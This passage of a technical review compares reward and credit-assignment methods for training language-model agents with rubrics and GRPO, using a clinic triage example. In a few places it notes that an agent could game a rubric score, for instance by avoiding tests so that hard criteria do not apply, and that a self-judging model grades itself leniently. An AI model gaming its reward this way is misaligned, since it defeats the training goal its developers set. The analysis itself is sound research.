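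**Dividing by length.** The GRPO formula that He and colleagues use divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token counts for less in a long output. The cancellation fails when an episode's length depends on what the agent did. Suppose a good follow-up after U requires a conversation with a surgeon, which makes the episode twice as long as the other three kinds. The first choice then gets half its credit only in the episodes where U went well, and U's average falls from −0.025 to 0.3 × 0.1975 + 0.7 × (−0.205) = −0.084. Dividing every trajectory's contribution by the same constant avoids this.

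Training often makes several updates from one batch, or receives a long episode after shorter ones have already changed the model, so the model being updated is no longer the one that generated the trajectory. GRPO limits the resulting error with clipping. It compares each token's probability under the new and old models, and stops pushing that probability up or down once the ratio has moved too far, commonly by about 20%. Clipping has no effect on the first update from fresh trajectories. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the trajectory. Li and colleagues point out that clipping tokens one at a time is not equivalent to this, and that the exact product is too noisy to use on long episodes. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more probable, the whole trajectory is 2.7 times as probable, but no token is close enough to the limit to be clipped.

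Li and colleagues describe another problem, specific to agents. Many agents work from a shortened or summarised history, but training recalculates the probabilities from the full history, so the ratios are wrong from the first update.

### How many episodes the noise costs

Even an unbiased signal may be too noisy to use. At p = 0.3, scores after U have a standard deviation of 0.275 and scores after R one of 0.046. With n episodes on each route, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

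√((0.0756 + 0.0021) / n)

The true difference is 0.05. For this to equal two standard errors, n must be about 125, or 250 episodes in all. All of the noise comes from the follow-up, which varies between episodes while the credit for the first choice stays the same.

Rollout groups usually contain far fewer trajectories, such as the six in *DRACO* or the eight in the computer-use experiments described below. In a group of eight split evenly between the routes, the urgent work-ups score higher overall 35% of the time, even though R is the better choice for this agent.

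Training takes many small steps whose errors partly cancel, so it doesn't need a difference of two standard errors before each update. But the agent changes during training. Its follow-up improves faster than its first choice, and once the follow-up is good more than 40% of the time, U becomes the better choice. So some earlier episodes trained the agent toward what is now the worse choice. The noise also depends on how reliable the follow-up is. At p = 0.9 the routes differ by 0.25, and about three episodes on each are enough to separate them by two standard errors.

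The shared-score gradient can get noisier as episodes get longer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that if the score lies between 0 and 1, the gradient's variance is at most C × H, where H is the number of actions and C is an upper bound on the average squared size of each action's gradient term. They also measured GRPO's *noise scale*, the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient, which indicates roughly how many trajectories a batch needs to give a reliable gradient direction. Lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 actions raised the noise scale from 13 to 533 in a simulated pendulum swing-up task and from 144 to 4,032 in a simulated running-robot task.

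However, the problem may be the share of routine turns rather than the length of the episode. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) separates critical turns, where the choice of action affects the score, from routine turns, where every action the agent might take leads to the same distribution of scores. Exact per-step credit would be zero at a routine turn. A shared score instead gives that turn positive or negative credit in each episode, and these values cancel only on average. If ρ is the fraction of turns that are critical, perfect per-step credit improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. Per-step credit therefore helps less in a long episode of mostly critical turns than in an equally long one of mostly routine turns.

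They tested this in an artificial maze of doors. With one critical turn in 51, exact credit had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a shared score. In a separate training experiment that estimated credit by sampling, the shared score took about 2.1 times as many updates to reach the target, and when every turn was critical the two took equally long. The shared score therefore slowed training much less than the difference in signal-to-noise ratio would lead one to expect, at least in a maze. They ran no language-model agents, and nobody seems to have measured ρ for one.

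### Discounting by position

A cheap way to treat steps differently is to give later ones more credit. Meta's OpenEnv, a code library for building environments in which agents train, includes a rubric class that does this. In an episode of T steps, numbered from 0, step t receives

rₜ = γ^(T−1−t) × final score

With γ = 1, every step gets the full score, and with γ = 0, only the last step gets any. At the default of 0.99, the first step of a 30-step episode gets 75% of the score, compared with 5% at γ = 0.9.

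These percentages depend only on a step's position. Discounting makes sense when an action's effects fade quickly, but a triage choice comes first and determines everything after it. Discounting also doesn't make the first choice easier to learn when episodes have equal lengths. It shrinks the difference between U and R by the same factor as the noise, so telling U from R still takes 125 episodes per route.

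When trajectories differ in length, discounting can reward a short, careless one more than a long, well-handled one. Suppose a perfectly handled urgent work-up takes ten steps and scores 0.9, while a careless routine booking takes two steps and scores 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the first step of the work-up receives 0.9⁹ × 0.9 = 0.35, while the first step of the booking receives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The agent would learn to avoid ordering tests even if it never mishandled a result. At γ = 0.99, the first step of the work-up receives more than that of the booking, 0.82 versus 0.50.

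### Grading every step, then sharing the average

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, collect much more information about individual steps and still give them all the same advantage. Their judge reads the trajectory of an agent that operates desktop software. It scores the whole trajectory and sorts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed step score. Completing a sub-goal is worth +0.15, correcting an earlier error +0.05, an ordinary correct step 0, a detour −0.05, and a wrong action that affects the result −0.15. The reward for a trajectory of N steps is

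R = trajectory score + (2/N) × (sum of the step scores)

GRPO standardises R within a group of eight and applies the result to every step.

The step scores are averaged because a sum would let the agent earn a higher score simply by taking more steps. But averaging also shrinks the penalty for a wrong action as the episode gets longer, from 0.06 in a five-step episode to 0.03 if five ordinary steps are added.

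Across two models and three sets of OSWorld tasks, agents trained on this reward had a test success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained on the benchmark's own rule-based checks. The difference is about 2.9 standard errors, even though the same checks graded the test, which should have favoured the agents trained on them. The contribution of the step scores is less certain. In the one setting where Wan and colleagues removed them, test success dropped from 38.8% to 33.6%. Repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 5-point gap between two single runs is suggestive but not conclusive.

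They also tried adding each step's own score to that step's reward. Test success changed by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 points on the three task sets with one model, and by −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3 with the other. They found no consistent gain, so they kept the shared score and left per-step credit to future work. Inaccurate step labels are one likely reason. On their human-labelled benchmark, the judge found only 33% of the erroneous steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors. Averaging scores over the episode dilutes the judge's mistakes, whereas a per-step reward trains the model on each one directly.

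### When a shared score is enough

Short episodes are the easiest case for giving every step the same score, because less can happen after a step to obscure its effect. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) report gains from turn-level credit in long searches, but they accept that outcome rewards are reliable over short horizons.

With enough rollouts, a shared score can also work nearly as well as token-level credit on longer tasks. Wei and colleagues trained agents to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and compared GRPO, which uses a shared score, with a method that uses a critic to credit individual tokens. The critic method scored up to 5.9 points higher when each update used 128 or 512 trajectories. At 2,048, the gap was at most 0.6 points, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the same pattern appeared in their repeated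 runs on single-turn maths problems.

Whether it is practical to collect and score that many trajectories depends on the environment and the judge. Chen and colleagues found that collecting complete trajectories took about 8.5 times as long as generating the same number of turns in parallel, mostly because the agent has to wait for the software it is operating. Each trajectory must then be scored against the rubric. The *ResidencyRL* judge makes eight calls per trajectory, so it would need 2,000 calls to score the 250 trajectories for the clinic's first choice. A physician who took ten minutes per trajectory would need about 42 hours to score them.

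Giving every step the same score, with the mean subtracted, is a sensible place to start when consultations last a few turns, the automatic judge is cheap, and each update uses several hundred episodes. It is a poor choice for a 60-turn consultation that a specialist has to read in full.

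## Tracing rubric verdicts back to steps after the episode

A specialist who reads a 60-turn consultation against a rubric can usually point to the turns that made it meet or fail each criterion. Step attribution uses this information. The judge still scores the finished episode, and a formula then sets each step's share of the result.

Gandhi and colleagues built DRACO to trace rubric verdicts back to steps after the episode. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, including a music player and a payment service, in which an agent carries out a user's request by writing code. Each block of code is one step. AppWorld comes with programs that check whether the agent completed the task, but DRACO doesn't use them in training. Its reward comes entirely from a rubric.

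### From verdicts to step advantages

The rubric differs from task to task and changes as the agent improves. A language-model judge, GPT-5.4, first proposes criteria from the task description. It then reads the six trajectories in the rollout group, proposes further criteria for the mistakes in each, and merges everything into one list. DRACO keeps a criterion only if at least one of the six trajectories fails it, because a criterion that all of them pass can't separate them. If a trajectory passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its score is

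R = (p − f) / (p + f)

The score weights all criteria equally and leaves out those that don't apply. An agent could therefore score higher by choosing a route where the hard criteria don't apply, just as the clinic agent could by never ordering tests.

GRPO turns the scores into an advantage A for each trajectory. The judge then gets the numbered steps and the verdicts, and lists the steps that caused each verdict. It must count a step as a cause if removing or changing that step would have altered the verdict, and it must cite at least one step for every pass or fail. For an omission, the judge cites the point where the agent should have acted.

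The quality of step j is the fraction of passes among the criteria that cite it:

Qⱼ = pⱼ / (pⱼ + fⱼ)

A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The quality then determines a weight, which depends on whether the trajectory did better or worse than its group:

wⱼ = Qⱼ if A ≥ 0, and wⱼ = 1 − Qⱼ if A < 0

In an above-average trajectory, the good steps therefore get most of the encouragement. In a below-average one, the bad steps get most of the discouragement. Finally, every token in step j gets the advantage

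aⱼ = A × (N / nⱼ) × (wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ)

where nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all the steps together. The last factor is the step's share. Adding up aⱼ over all the tokens gives A × N, because the shares add up to 1. Plain GRPO gives A to each of the same N tokens, so its total is also A × N. DRACO moves the push around within the trajectory without making it larger or smaller.

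### A logged rollout with five criteria

Gandhi and colleagues applied these formulas to a real training rollout of seven steps. Of the five criteria that applied, the agent failed three (here called C1, C2 and C3) and passed two (C4 and C5). The verdicts and citations come from the training log. The last column also uses token counts that the researchers made up for illustration, and sets A to 1.

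| Step | Passed criteria citing it | Failed criteria citing it | Quality | Share of the push | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C5 | none | 1.00 | 23% | 1.81 |
| 2 | C5 | none | 1.00 | 23% | 1.81 |
| 3 | C5 | C3 | 0.50 | 12% | 1.21 |
| 4 | C5 | C1, C3 | 0.33 | 8% | 0.48 |
| 5 | C4, C5 | C2, C3 | 0.50 | 12% | 1.21 |
| 6 | C5 | C1, C2 | 0.33 | 8% | 0.40 |
| 7 | none | none | 0.61 | 14% | 0.74 |

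The trajectory scored (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. This was still above average because the rest of its group scored lower, so every step in it received some positive credit, including steps 4 and 6, each of which the judge blamed for two failures.

One vague criterion can determine where most of the credit goes. Steps 1 and 2 get three times the influence of steps 4 and 6, but the only evidence in favour of steps 1 and 2 is C5, a broad criterion that cites six of the seven steps. If the judge had not written C5 and the trajectory had still scored above average, steps 1 and 2 would have no citations and would inherit a low average quality. Their shares would fall from 23% to 14% each, and step 5's share would rise from 12% to 57%.

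DRACO usually has this little evidence about a step. In the same training run, the median number of criteria citing a step was one, and the mean was 1.95. Most cited steps therefore had a quality of exactly 0 or 1, based on a single verdict.

### Results on AppWorld

Gandhi and colleagues trained the same 27-billion-parameter model in four ways to separate the effect of step credit from that of the changing rubrics. The fixed rubric had 21 general criteria, which GPT-5.4 derived from 720 trajectories before training began. The researchers tested each trained model on 168 ordinary tasks (test_normal) and 417 harder ones that involve unfamiliar apps (test_challenge). A scenario is a set of related tasks and counts as complete only if the agent solves all of them. Scores are percentages.

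| | Fixed rubric, shared score | Fixed rubric, step credit | Changing rubrics, shared score | Changing rubrics, step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test_normal, tasks solved | 81.1 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| test_normal, scenarios completed | 59.9 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 70.6 |
| test_challenge, tasks solved | 60.5 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| test_challenge, tasks solved in all three runs | 45.6 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
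| test_challenge, scenarios completed | 42.4 | 39.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |

The untrained model solved 69.4% of the test_normal tasks, and the same model trained on AppWorld's own checks solved 80.0%. Impressively, a rubric alone can match or beat a reward based on whether the agent completed the task. But training on random rewards reached 74.0%, so some of the gain over the untrained model depends little on the content of the reward.

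The evidence for step credit itself is weaker. With changing rubrics, it added 3.2 points on test_normal, or about five tasks out of 168. With the fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on test_normal, but on test_challenge it lowered the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 3.7 points and the share of completed scenarios by 3.2 points. The simplest version, with a fixed rubric and a shared score, was the most consistent of the four on the harder tasks. Even with changing rubrics, step credit lowered scenario completion on the medium-difficulty test_challenge tasks from 32.9% to 29.6%.

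Each figure averages three late checkpoints from one training run, with three evaluations of each, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. For the three versions other than full DRACO, the test_normal task score had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.3 points across checkpoints. A 3.2-point difference between single runs is therefore encouraging but not decisive.

### When step credit has nothing to divide

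Step credit can favour one step over another only if the verdicts on a trajectory are mixed. If every verdict is a pass, all the steps have a quality of 1 and get equal shares. Gandhi and colleagues found that the verdicts gave the formula no way to distinguish between steps in 76.4% of rollouts under the fixed rubric and 48.1% under the changing ones.

The fixed rubric became too easy, with the agent passing around 95% of its criteria within about 25 of the 100 training updates. Under this rubric, the share of rollouts on which step credit had no effect rose from 23.6% in the first ten updates to 91.9% in the last quarter of training. Under the changing rubrics, that share rose from 29.7% to only 56.5%, because the judge kept writing criteria that some trajectory in the group would fail. Failures made up 26.7% of the verdicts under changing rubrics, compared with 5.5% under the fixed one.

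This explains why step credit gained so little with the fixed rubric, but it makes the losses on test_challenge harder to explain. A mechanism that was inactive in three-quarters of rollouts seems unlikely to have caused a 3.7-point loss. Ordinary variation between training runs is one possible cause, and it could equally have produced part of the 3.2-point gain.

Another possible cause is the division by nⱼ. Gandhi and colleagues describe training on unanimous rollouts as identical to plain GRPO, but their formula gives each step the same total credit, so a token in a short step gets more than a token in a long one. None of the four versions tests this division separately from the judge's citations. A version with equal step shares in every trajectory would do so.

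An expert's rubric usually stays the same throughout training, so the fixed-rubric comparison is more relevant to a clinic. It gives little reason to expect much from step credit unless the expert's criteria stay difficult for longer than AppWorld's did. They may well do so, since the medical agent in *ResidencyRL* still missed danger signs in 31.5% of difficult cases after training. A team can easily check this before adopting step credit by counting how many of its stored trajectories have both passes and fails.

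### The cost of judging, and a lenient alternative

Using GPT-5.4 to write the rubrics, score the trajectories and attribute the verdicts cost $1,607 over 100 updates, or about $1 for each group of six trajectories. Each group needs about 20 calls to the judge. If an expert has already written the rubric, it needs only 12, six for scoring and six for attribution.

Gandhi and colleagues also let the model being trained judge its own trajectories, which reduced the cost to $316. That version solved 81.1% of test_normal tasks, the same as a shared score with a fixed rubric. It solved 61.0% of test_challenge tasks on average, but only 36.9% in all three runs, while the four versions that GPT-5.4 judged solved 41.9% to 45.6% in all three.

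A simpler form of this self-judge, which made one call per trajectory without reasoning first, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%. Nearly all the self-judge's errors were lenient. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. Its false-pass rate rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. To counteract this leniency, the version in the cost comparison reasons before judging and records a pass only if three separate calls agree.

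The self-judge was worse at writing criteria than at applying them. It reproduced only about a fifth of the criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote, though GPT-5.4 itself reproduced only 43% when it wrote criteria for two trajectories of the same task. When merging proposals, the self-judge kept 15.3 criteria per group, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4, and every trajectory passed most of the extra ones. An expert rubric avoids this problem because the model only has to apply it.

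Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency the safer kind of error because it mostly narrows the differences between scores without changing their order. But it also harms step credit. If a false pass replaces the only failure in a trajectory, the verdicts become unanimous and the formula has nothing to divide among the steps. And if a bad step's only citation is a false pass, its quality is 1, so it gets no blame even in a poor trajectory.

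### Whether the update still improves the original score

Since no weight is negative, every step's advantage is either zero or has the same sign as A. Training therefore cannot reinforce a good step in a below-average trajectory or penalize a bad step in an above-average one. In the clinic, an urgent work-up followed by a careful handover scores 0.9, well above average, and training will encourage its second step even though the agent forgot to ask about medicines and allergies.

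This protects against a bad judge, because the judge can't turn encouragement for a good trajectory into discouragement. But even if an error is common in above-average trajectories, training discourages it only when it appears in below-average ones.

A more serious problem is that the reweighted updates don't always raise the episode score on average, as the clinic example shows. Suppose the two steps have equal lengths and the judge cites the step at which the agent settled each criterion. If the first step is an urgent work-up (U), it settles the same-day examination criterion, and the follow-up settles the other three. If the first step is a routine booking (R), it fails the examination criterion but already leaves the patient with a clinician, so it settles two criteria and the follow-up settles the other two. With scores measured from the true average of 0.505, DRACO's rule gives the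 following credit.

| Episode | Quality of first step | Quality of follow-up | Score minus average | Credit to first step | Credit to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, well | 1 | 0.67 | +0.395 | +0.474 | +0.316 |
| U, badly | 1 | 0 | −0.205 | 0 | −0.410 |
| R, well | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.095 | +0.095 | +0.095 |
| R, badly | 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.007 |

The agent follows up well three times in ten, so the average credit is 0.3 × 0.474 = +0.142 for choosing U and +0.026 for choosing R. The true advantages are −0.025 for U and +0.025 for R. The update therefore makes U more likely, although R scores higher for this agent. Using the expert's weights instead of counting each verdict equally gives +0.13 for U and +0.03 for R, so U still gets more credit.

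A shared score gets this right on average because it credits the first step when the follow-up goes well and blames it when the follow-up goes badly. DRACO's rule keeps the credit but removes the blame, so here its estimate ranks U and R in the wrong order. The estimate is also less noisy, so about 15 episodes on each route are enough to separate U from R by two standard errors, compared with 125 for the shared score.

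Whether this does any harm depends on what else the agent can learn. The rule gives the follow-up after U the correct sign in both cases, so the follow-up should improve. Once the agent does it well more than 40% of the time, U really is the better choice, and the bias has only made the agent switch to U early. But if the follow-up can't improve, perhaps because the surgeon answers only three calls in ten, the rule would keep favoring U until the agent always chose it, and the average score would fall from 0.505 to 0.48.

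DRACO's formula adds a further bias by dividing by the length of the step. When an episode is already going well, whatever the agent does next will probably end in an above-average score. With a shared score, this effect cancels out on average. But dividing by length gives short steps a larger multiplier, so training favours short steps when the episode is going well and long ones when it is going badly, regardless of their merits.

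Gandhi and colleagues note that their formula preserves the sum of the advantages but not the direction of the update, and that a badly mistaken judge could make step-level credit work worse than giving every step the same score. They also acknowledge that better task results don't show that credit reached the right steps, because an agent can improve when the wrong steps get credit and fail to improve when the right ones do. They don't report how well the judge agrees with human annotators. The attribution prompt has the judge say what would have happened if a step had been different, but the judge answers only from reading the trajectory. Restoring the environment at that step and trying another action would test that answer directly.

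### Adding step scores instead of dividing the total

If a step's credit is added to its trajectory's advantage, the step can end up with the opposite sign from the trajectory. SRaR, the method in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adds step credit in this way for maths problems. The model writes its solution under numbered step headings, and a program checks the final answer. For each problem, GPT-5 compares correct and flawed solutions and writes a short rubric that lists reasoning steps the solution should contain, known errors, and unusually good ideas.

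A judge decides whether each item is present and names the step it belongs to. The items of each kind share a fixed budget of points, which is 0.8 for expected reasoning, −1 for errors and 1 for good ideas. SRaR adds up the points for each step, giving a total d. It then compares this with the totals for the same-numbered step in the other solutions to the same problem, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every token in the step gets

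advantage = outcome advantage + (d − μ) / σ

If four of the eight solutions in a group are correct, each correct solution has an outcome advantage of about +1. If the third step of a correct solution falls 1.5 standard deviations below the average third step, that step's total is about −0.5. Training then discourages that step, whereas DRACO cannot discourage any step in an above-average trajectory.

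With an 8-billion-parameter model, SRaR averaged 72.5% on six maths benchmarks. Training with the same kind of rubric but a single score for the whole solution gave 69.0%, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only the final answer, gave 67.3%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, SRaR's lead over the single rubric score was 2.75 points. SRaR also reduced self-correction loops, which appeared in 26.5% of its solutions on one competition benchmark, compared with 48.1% for the model trained on a single rubric score.

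Without standardisation, the average fell to 56.8% and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. Most solutions earn some of the same rubric points, and training rewards all of them for those points unless it subtracts the mean. Merging the rubric and outcome rewards into a single advantage lowered the score by only about half a point.

Xie and colleagues also judged the individual steps of 1,000 solutions and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with incorrect answers were right. They treat this as a defect of giving every step the same score. But these percentages, like the count of valid steps in failed computer-use episodes, measure noise in single trajectories, not an error that remains after averaging over many.

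More usefully, they compared the judge's attributions with human ones. Two authors annotated 664 rubric items from 100 training solutions. They agreed with the judge 89.3% of the time on whether the solution satisfied an item and, where both named a particular step, 80.7% of the time on which step. So nearly one in five of those attributions differed from the human choice, even though solutions in this task average only about five steps. An agent's trajectory has many more steps that the judge could wrongly pick. Asking the judge repeatedly wouldn't fix this, because it named the same step 99.7% of the time when asked again about the same solution.

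The method may not carry over well to agents. Xie and colleagues tested it only on maths and code, and comparing steps by number assumes that steps with the same number do similar jobs. In the clinic, the agent might read a scan at the second step of one episode and confirm an appointment at the second step of another. First steps are comparable, since they all respond to the same message, but the method can mislead even there.

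If the expert's weights serve as points, U earns 3 at the first step for the examination, and R earns 5 for leaving the patient with a clinician. R therefore has the higher step score, however good the follow-up is. If the agent follows up well 90% of the time, U averages 0.84 over the episode and R only 0.59. In a large group split evenly between the routes, the standardised step scores differ by 2 in favour of R, while the standardised episode scores differ by only 1.4 in favour of U, so training would lead the agent to choose R. An urgent work-up makes another six points available at the second step, but the first step's score includes none of them.

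### Looking back from a successful ending

A step's value can also be estimated by asking how typical the action was of episodes that ended well. Suppose success in the clinic means that a clinician sees the case through. This happens in 30% of episodes after U and in all of them after R, or 65% overall. The agent starts with U half the time, but only 23% of the successful episodes start with it. Dividing 0.23 by 0.5 gives 0.46, which is also 0.30 divided by 0.65. This holds generally, by Bayes' rule. The ratio

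(probability of the action, given success) / (probability of the action in general)

equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance of success before it. Multiplying the ratio by the average success rate gives the action value.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called HCAPO. Counting successful episodes isn't practical when actions are free text, so HCAPO shows the agent's own model the successful final state and measures the probability it then assigns to each action in the trajectory. This step generates no new text and took 8.3% of the training time. HCAPO turns these probabilities into ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies them by the final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining. It then standardises the results within the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

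HCAPO only approximates the ratio in the formula. The formula divides by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the ending, but HCAPO divides by the average hindsight probability of all the steps in the trajectory. An action that the model would have predicted with or without knowing the ending, such as confirming a date, has a true ratio of 1 and deserves no extra credit. HCAPO can still give it a high ratio just because the other steps were harder to predict.

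HCAPO has a limitation similar to DRACO's. It sets negative adjustments to zero in successful episodes, so it never discourages a bad step there. In failed episodes the reward is zero, and multiplying it by any ratio leaves it at zero, so the method can't pick out the good steps.

HCAPO still outperformed GRPO on both benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with HCAPO succeeded in 91.4% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded in 73.8%, compared with 66.1%. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different episodes, came within about a point of HCAPO on both. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. With a smaller model on ALFWorld, success rose steadily as the hindsight term got more weight, from 72.8% with none to 87.0% at full weight.

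All of this depends on knowing whether the agent succeeded, and the paper didn't try a rubric. A rubric-based version could show the model which criteria the episode passed, but the hindsight estimates are already weak for early decisions. In ALFWorld, the model easily recognised that cleaning an object had helped, but it sometimes gave low scores to the earlier actions that made the cleaning possible, such as going to the right place or opening a container. When each step's value was averaged with the next step's, success rose from 91.4% to 96.9% for the larger model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for the smaller one. Averaging carries credit back only one step, so it can help when an agent opens a cupboard just before taking something out, but not when a triage choice shows its effect twenty turns later.

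## Grading each step against the rubric

If the judge grades each step separately, nobody has to work out which steps led to a verdict on the whole trajectory. This takes many more judgements, and the expert has to decide how a criterion written for a finished case applies to a case still in progress.

### Turning criteria for a case into criteria for a step

Some of the clinic's criteria are easy to grade step by step. "Asks about medicines and allergies" describes a single action, so the judge can mark it as soon as the agent asks. "Leaves the patient with a clinician who will see the case through" describes a situation, so the judge can check after every step whether it holds. A criterion such as "avoids harmful advice" is met from the start until the agent violates it, so it works better as a penalty on that step. The judge should grade the overall clarity of the consultation at the end.

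In *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes step criteria for an agent that uses tools while talking to a user. It reads a recorded conversation and writes a checklist for each exchange, from the user's request to the agent's reply. Each item is a yes-or-no question with conditions for passing and failing, a weight, a pointer to the part of the recording it came from, and a list of the items that must pass before it. In one example, the agent has found that a van costs more than the user's $500 target, and the item passes if the agent offers a cheaper alternative and doesn't go on to write a caption.

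The checklists cost about $0.10 per conversation. An item based on one recording may require the approach used in that recording, so an expert should check that other good approaches also pass.

The size of a step determines how many verdicts the judge has to give. The CM2 judge goes through the checklist after every tool call or reply, and sees only the conversation so far. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger steps. It divides a research agent's work into planning, research, review and writing the answer, and scores all four stages in a single call to the judge. This requires far fewer judge calls, but the judge sees the whole trajectory, so a good final report may raise its score for a poor plan.

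### Paying for a criterion once

If the judge checks every criterion after every step, a criterion that stays satisfied could earn points again and again. CM2 pays for an item only when it changes from failed to passed:

rₛ,c = 1 if item c failed before step s, passes after it, and all its prerequisites had already passed; otherwise 0

The score for an episode with L exchanges is

R = (1/L) Σ w_c rₛ,c

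where w_c is the item's weight, the weights within each exchange add up to 1, and the sum covers every item and step.

The formula assumes that an item changes to "passed" only once, but an inconsistent judge might pass it, fail it and pass it again, and the formula would reward the agent twice. The program should record which items it has rewarded, and take the reward back if the agent really undoes its work, for instance by cancelling the surgeon.

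Dividing by L may also favor episodes that end early. An episode ends early if the agent fails an item marked as essential, because the user's next message comes from the recording and would no longer fit. If L counts only the exchanges the agent reached, as the notation suggests, an episode that scores 0.8 on its first exchange and stops there gets 0.8, while one that scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on three exchanges gets 0.67. Dividing by the number of exchanges in the recording would avoid this.

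In the clinic, paying for each criterion once splits the episode score as follows.

| Episode | Points for first step | Points for follow-up | Episode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, well | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| U, badly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| R, well | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R, badly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

These points add up to the episode score, so awarding them step by step doesn't change what the agent should aim for. But the designer still has to choose how many of the later points to count towards each step.

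If each step gets only its own points, the routine booking always scores higher than the urgent work-up (0.5 against 0.3), even for an agent that follows up perfectly. The alternative is to credit each step with its *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. For the first step, this is the whole episode score, so its average is correctly higher for the routine booking when the agent follows up well three times in ten, and for the urgent work-up when it does so nine times in ten.

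Reward-to-go leaves the first step's points out of the follow-up's credit, which removes some of the noise in a shared score. The first step's credit is as noisy as before, so grading each step makes late decisions easier to learn but doesn't help with the triage choice.

### How finely to assign the points

Zhang and colleagues used the same checklist verdicts in three ways. The trajectory-level version gives every step the standardised episode score, as GRPO does. The turn-level version takes the points earned in each exchange and standardises them against the points earned in the same exchange of the other rollouts. Every step in the exchange then receives that score.

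The step-level version calculates credit separately for each rubric item. Suppose a fraction b of the rollout group passes an item. Each step an agent takes while the item is still open gets 1 − b if that agent eventually passes the item and −b if it never does. The method then rescales these numbers and averages them over the open items. A wasted search therefore gets the same credit for an item as the later search that found the answer.

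Early in training, the step-level version improved fastest on validation tasks, followed by the turn-level version. Later, the finer versions collapsed sooner and more severely, while the trajectory-level version kept improving. Zhang and colleagues chose the trajectory-level version for their final model, which scored 26.8% on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 18.4% for a model trained to imitate the same set of conversations. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the scores were 68.2 and 55.3. Detailed criteria therefore made a good reward even though the final model's training gave every step the same credit.

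They attribute the collapse to noise in the judge and the simulated tools, which affects the updates more when each verdict applies to a smaller piece of the trajectory. That is plausible, but the turn-level version also ignores the effect of one exchange on later ones, so an agent isn't penalized for making the next exchange harder. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this bias from that of the noise.

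RubricEM includes later effects. If Rⱼ is the judge's score for stage j, the return for stage k is

Gₖ = Rₖ + Σ λₖⱼ Rⱼ, summed over the later stages j > k

where λₖⱼ is the share of a later stage's score that counts towards stage k. The method standardises Gₖ against the same stage in the other rollouts and gives the result to all the text the agent wrote in that stage.

The choice of λ can decide which action looks better. Suppose the clinic treats its two steps as stages, uses the points in the table as their scores, and has an agent that follows up well 90% of the time. The average return is 0.3 + 0.54λ for U and 0.5 + 0.09λ for R. If λ is below 0.44, the agent learns to choose R, although U is much better for it.

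Li and colleagues compared stage credit with scoring only the final answer by training the same starting model for 600 steps each way. Stage credit had the higher average over four research benchmarks. Their final 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained for longer, averaged 55.5, up from 49.2 before reinforcement learning. But they also trained it to write reusable lessons from past attempts, so only part of this gain comes from stage credit.

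### Credit for new evidence

A research agent may read ten pages before it writes anything that meets a criterion. *Dr.Credit* therefore credits the agent for finding evidence that would help it to meet one. The agent has two tools, a web search and a page reader. After the agent reads a page, a judge compares the page with one criterion at a time and with a list of the evidence that earlier pages have already supplied for it. The judge assigns one of three grades:

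- 0 if the page adds nothing new for this criterion
- 0.2 for a useful but partial clue
- 0.5 for direct, specific evidence on a central part of the criterion

The credit for reading the page is the sum of its grades over all the criteria, capped at 1. The sum doesn't use the criteria's weights, so a page that helps with a minor criterion can earn as much credit as a page that helps with the most important one. The method then adds the new evidence to the lists, so a later page that repeats it earns no credit for it.

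A search gets credit for the pages it led to. Suppose a search returns three links, and the agent later reads two of them, which earn 0.5 and 0.2. The search then earns 0.7. If the preview of the unread page supports a criterion by itself, the search earns another 0.1, for a total of 0.8. The total is again capped at 1.

The method standardises these credits over all the research steps in the rollout group and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

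step advantage = outcome advantage + (step credit − mean credit) / (standard deviation of credits)

The step that writes the final report gets only the outcome advantage.

The benchmark results favour step credit. GRPO and *Dr.Credit* started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same data and number of training steps.

| Benchmark | Questions | GRPO | *Dr.Credit* |
|---|---|---|---|
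| DeepRubric (held-out questions) | 128 | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| ResearchQA | 776 | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepResearchBench | 100 | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
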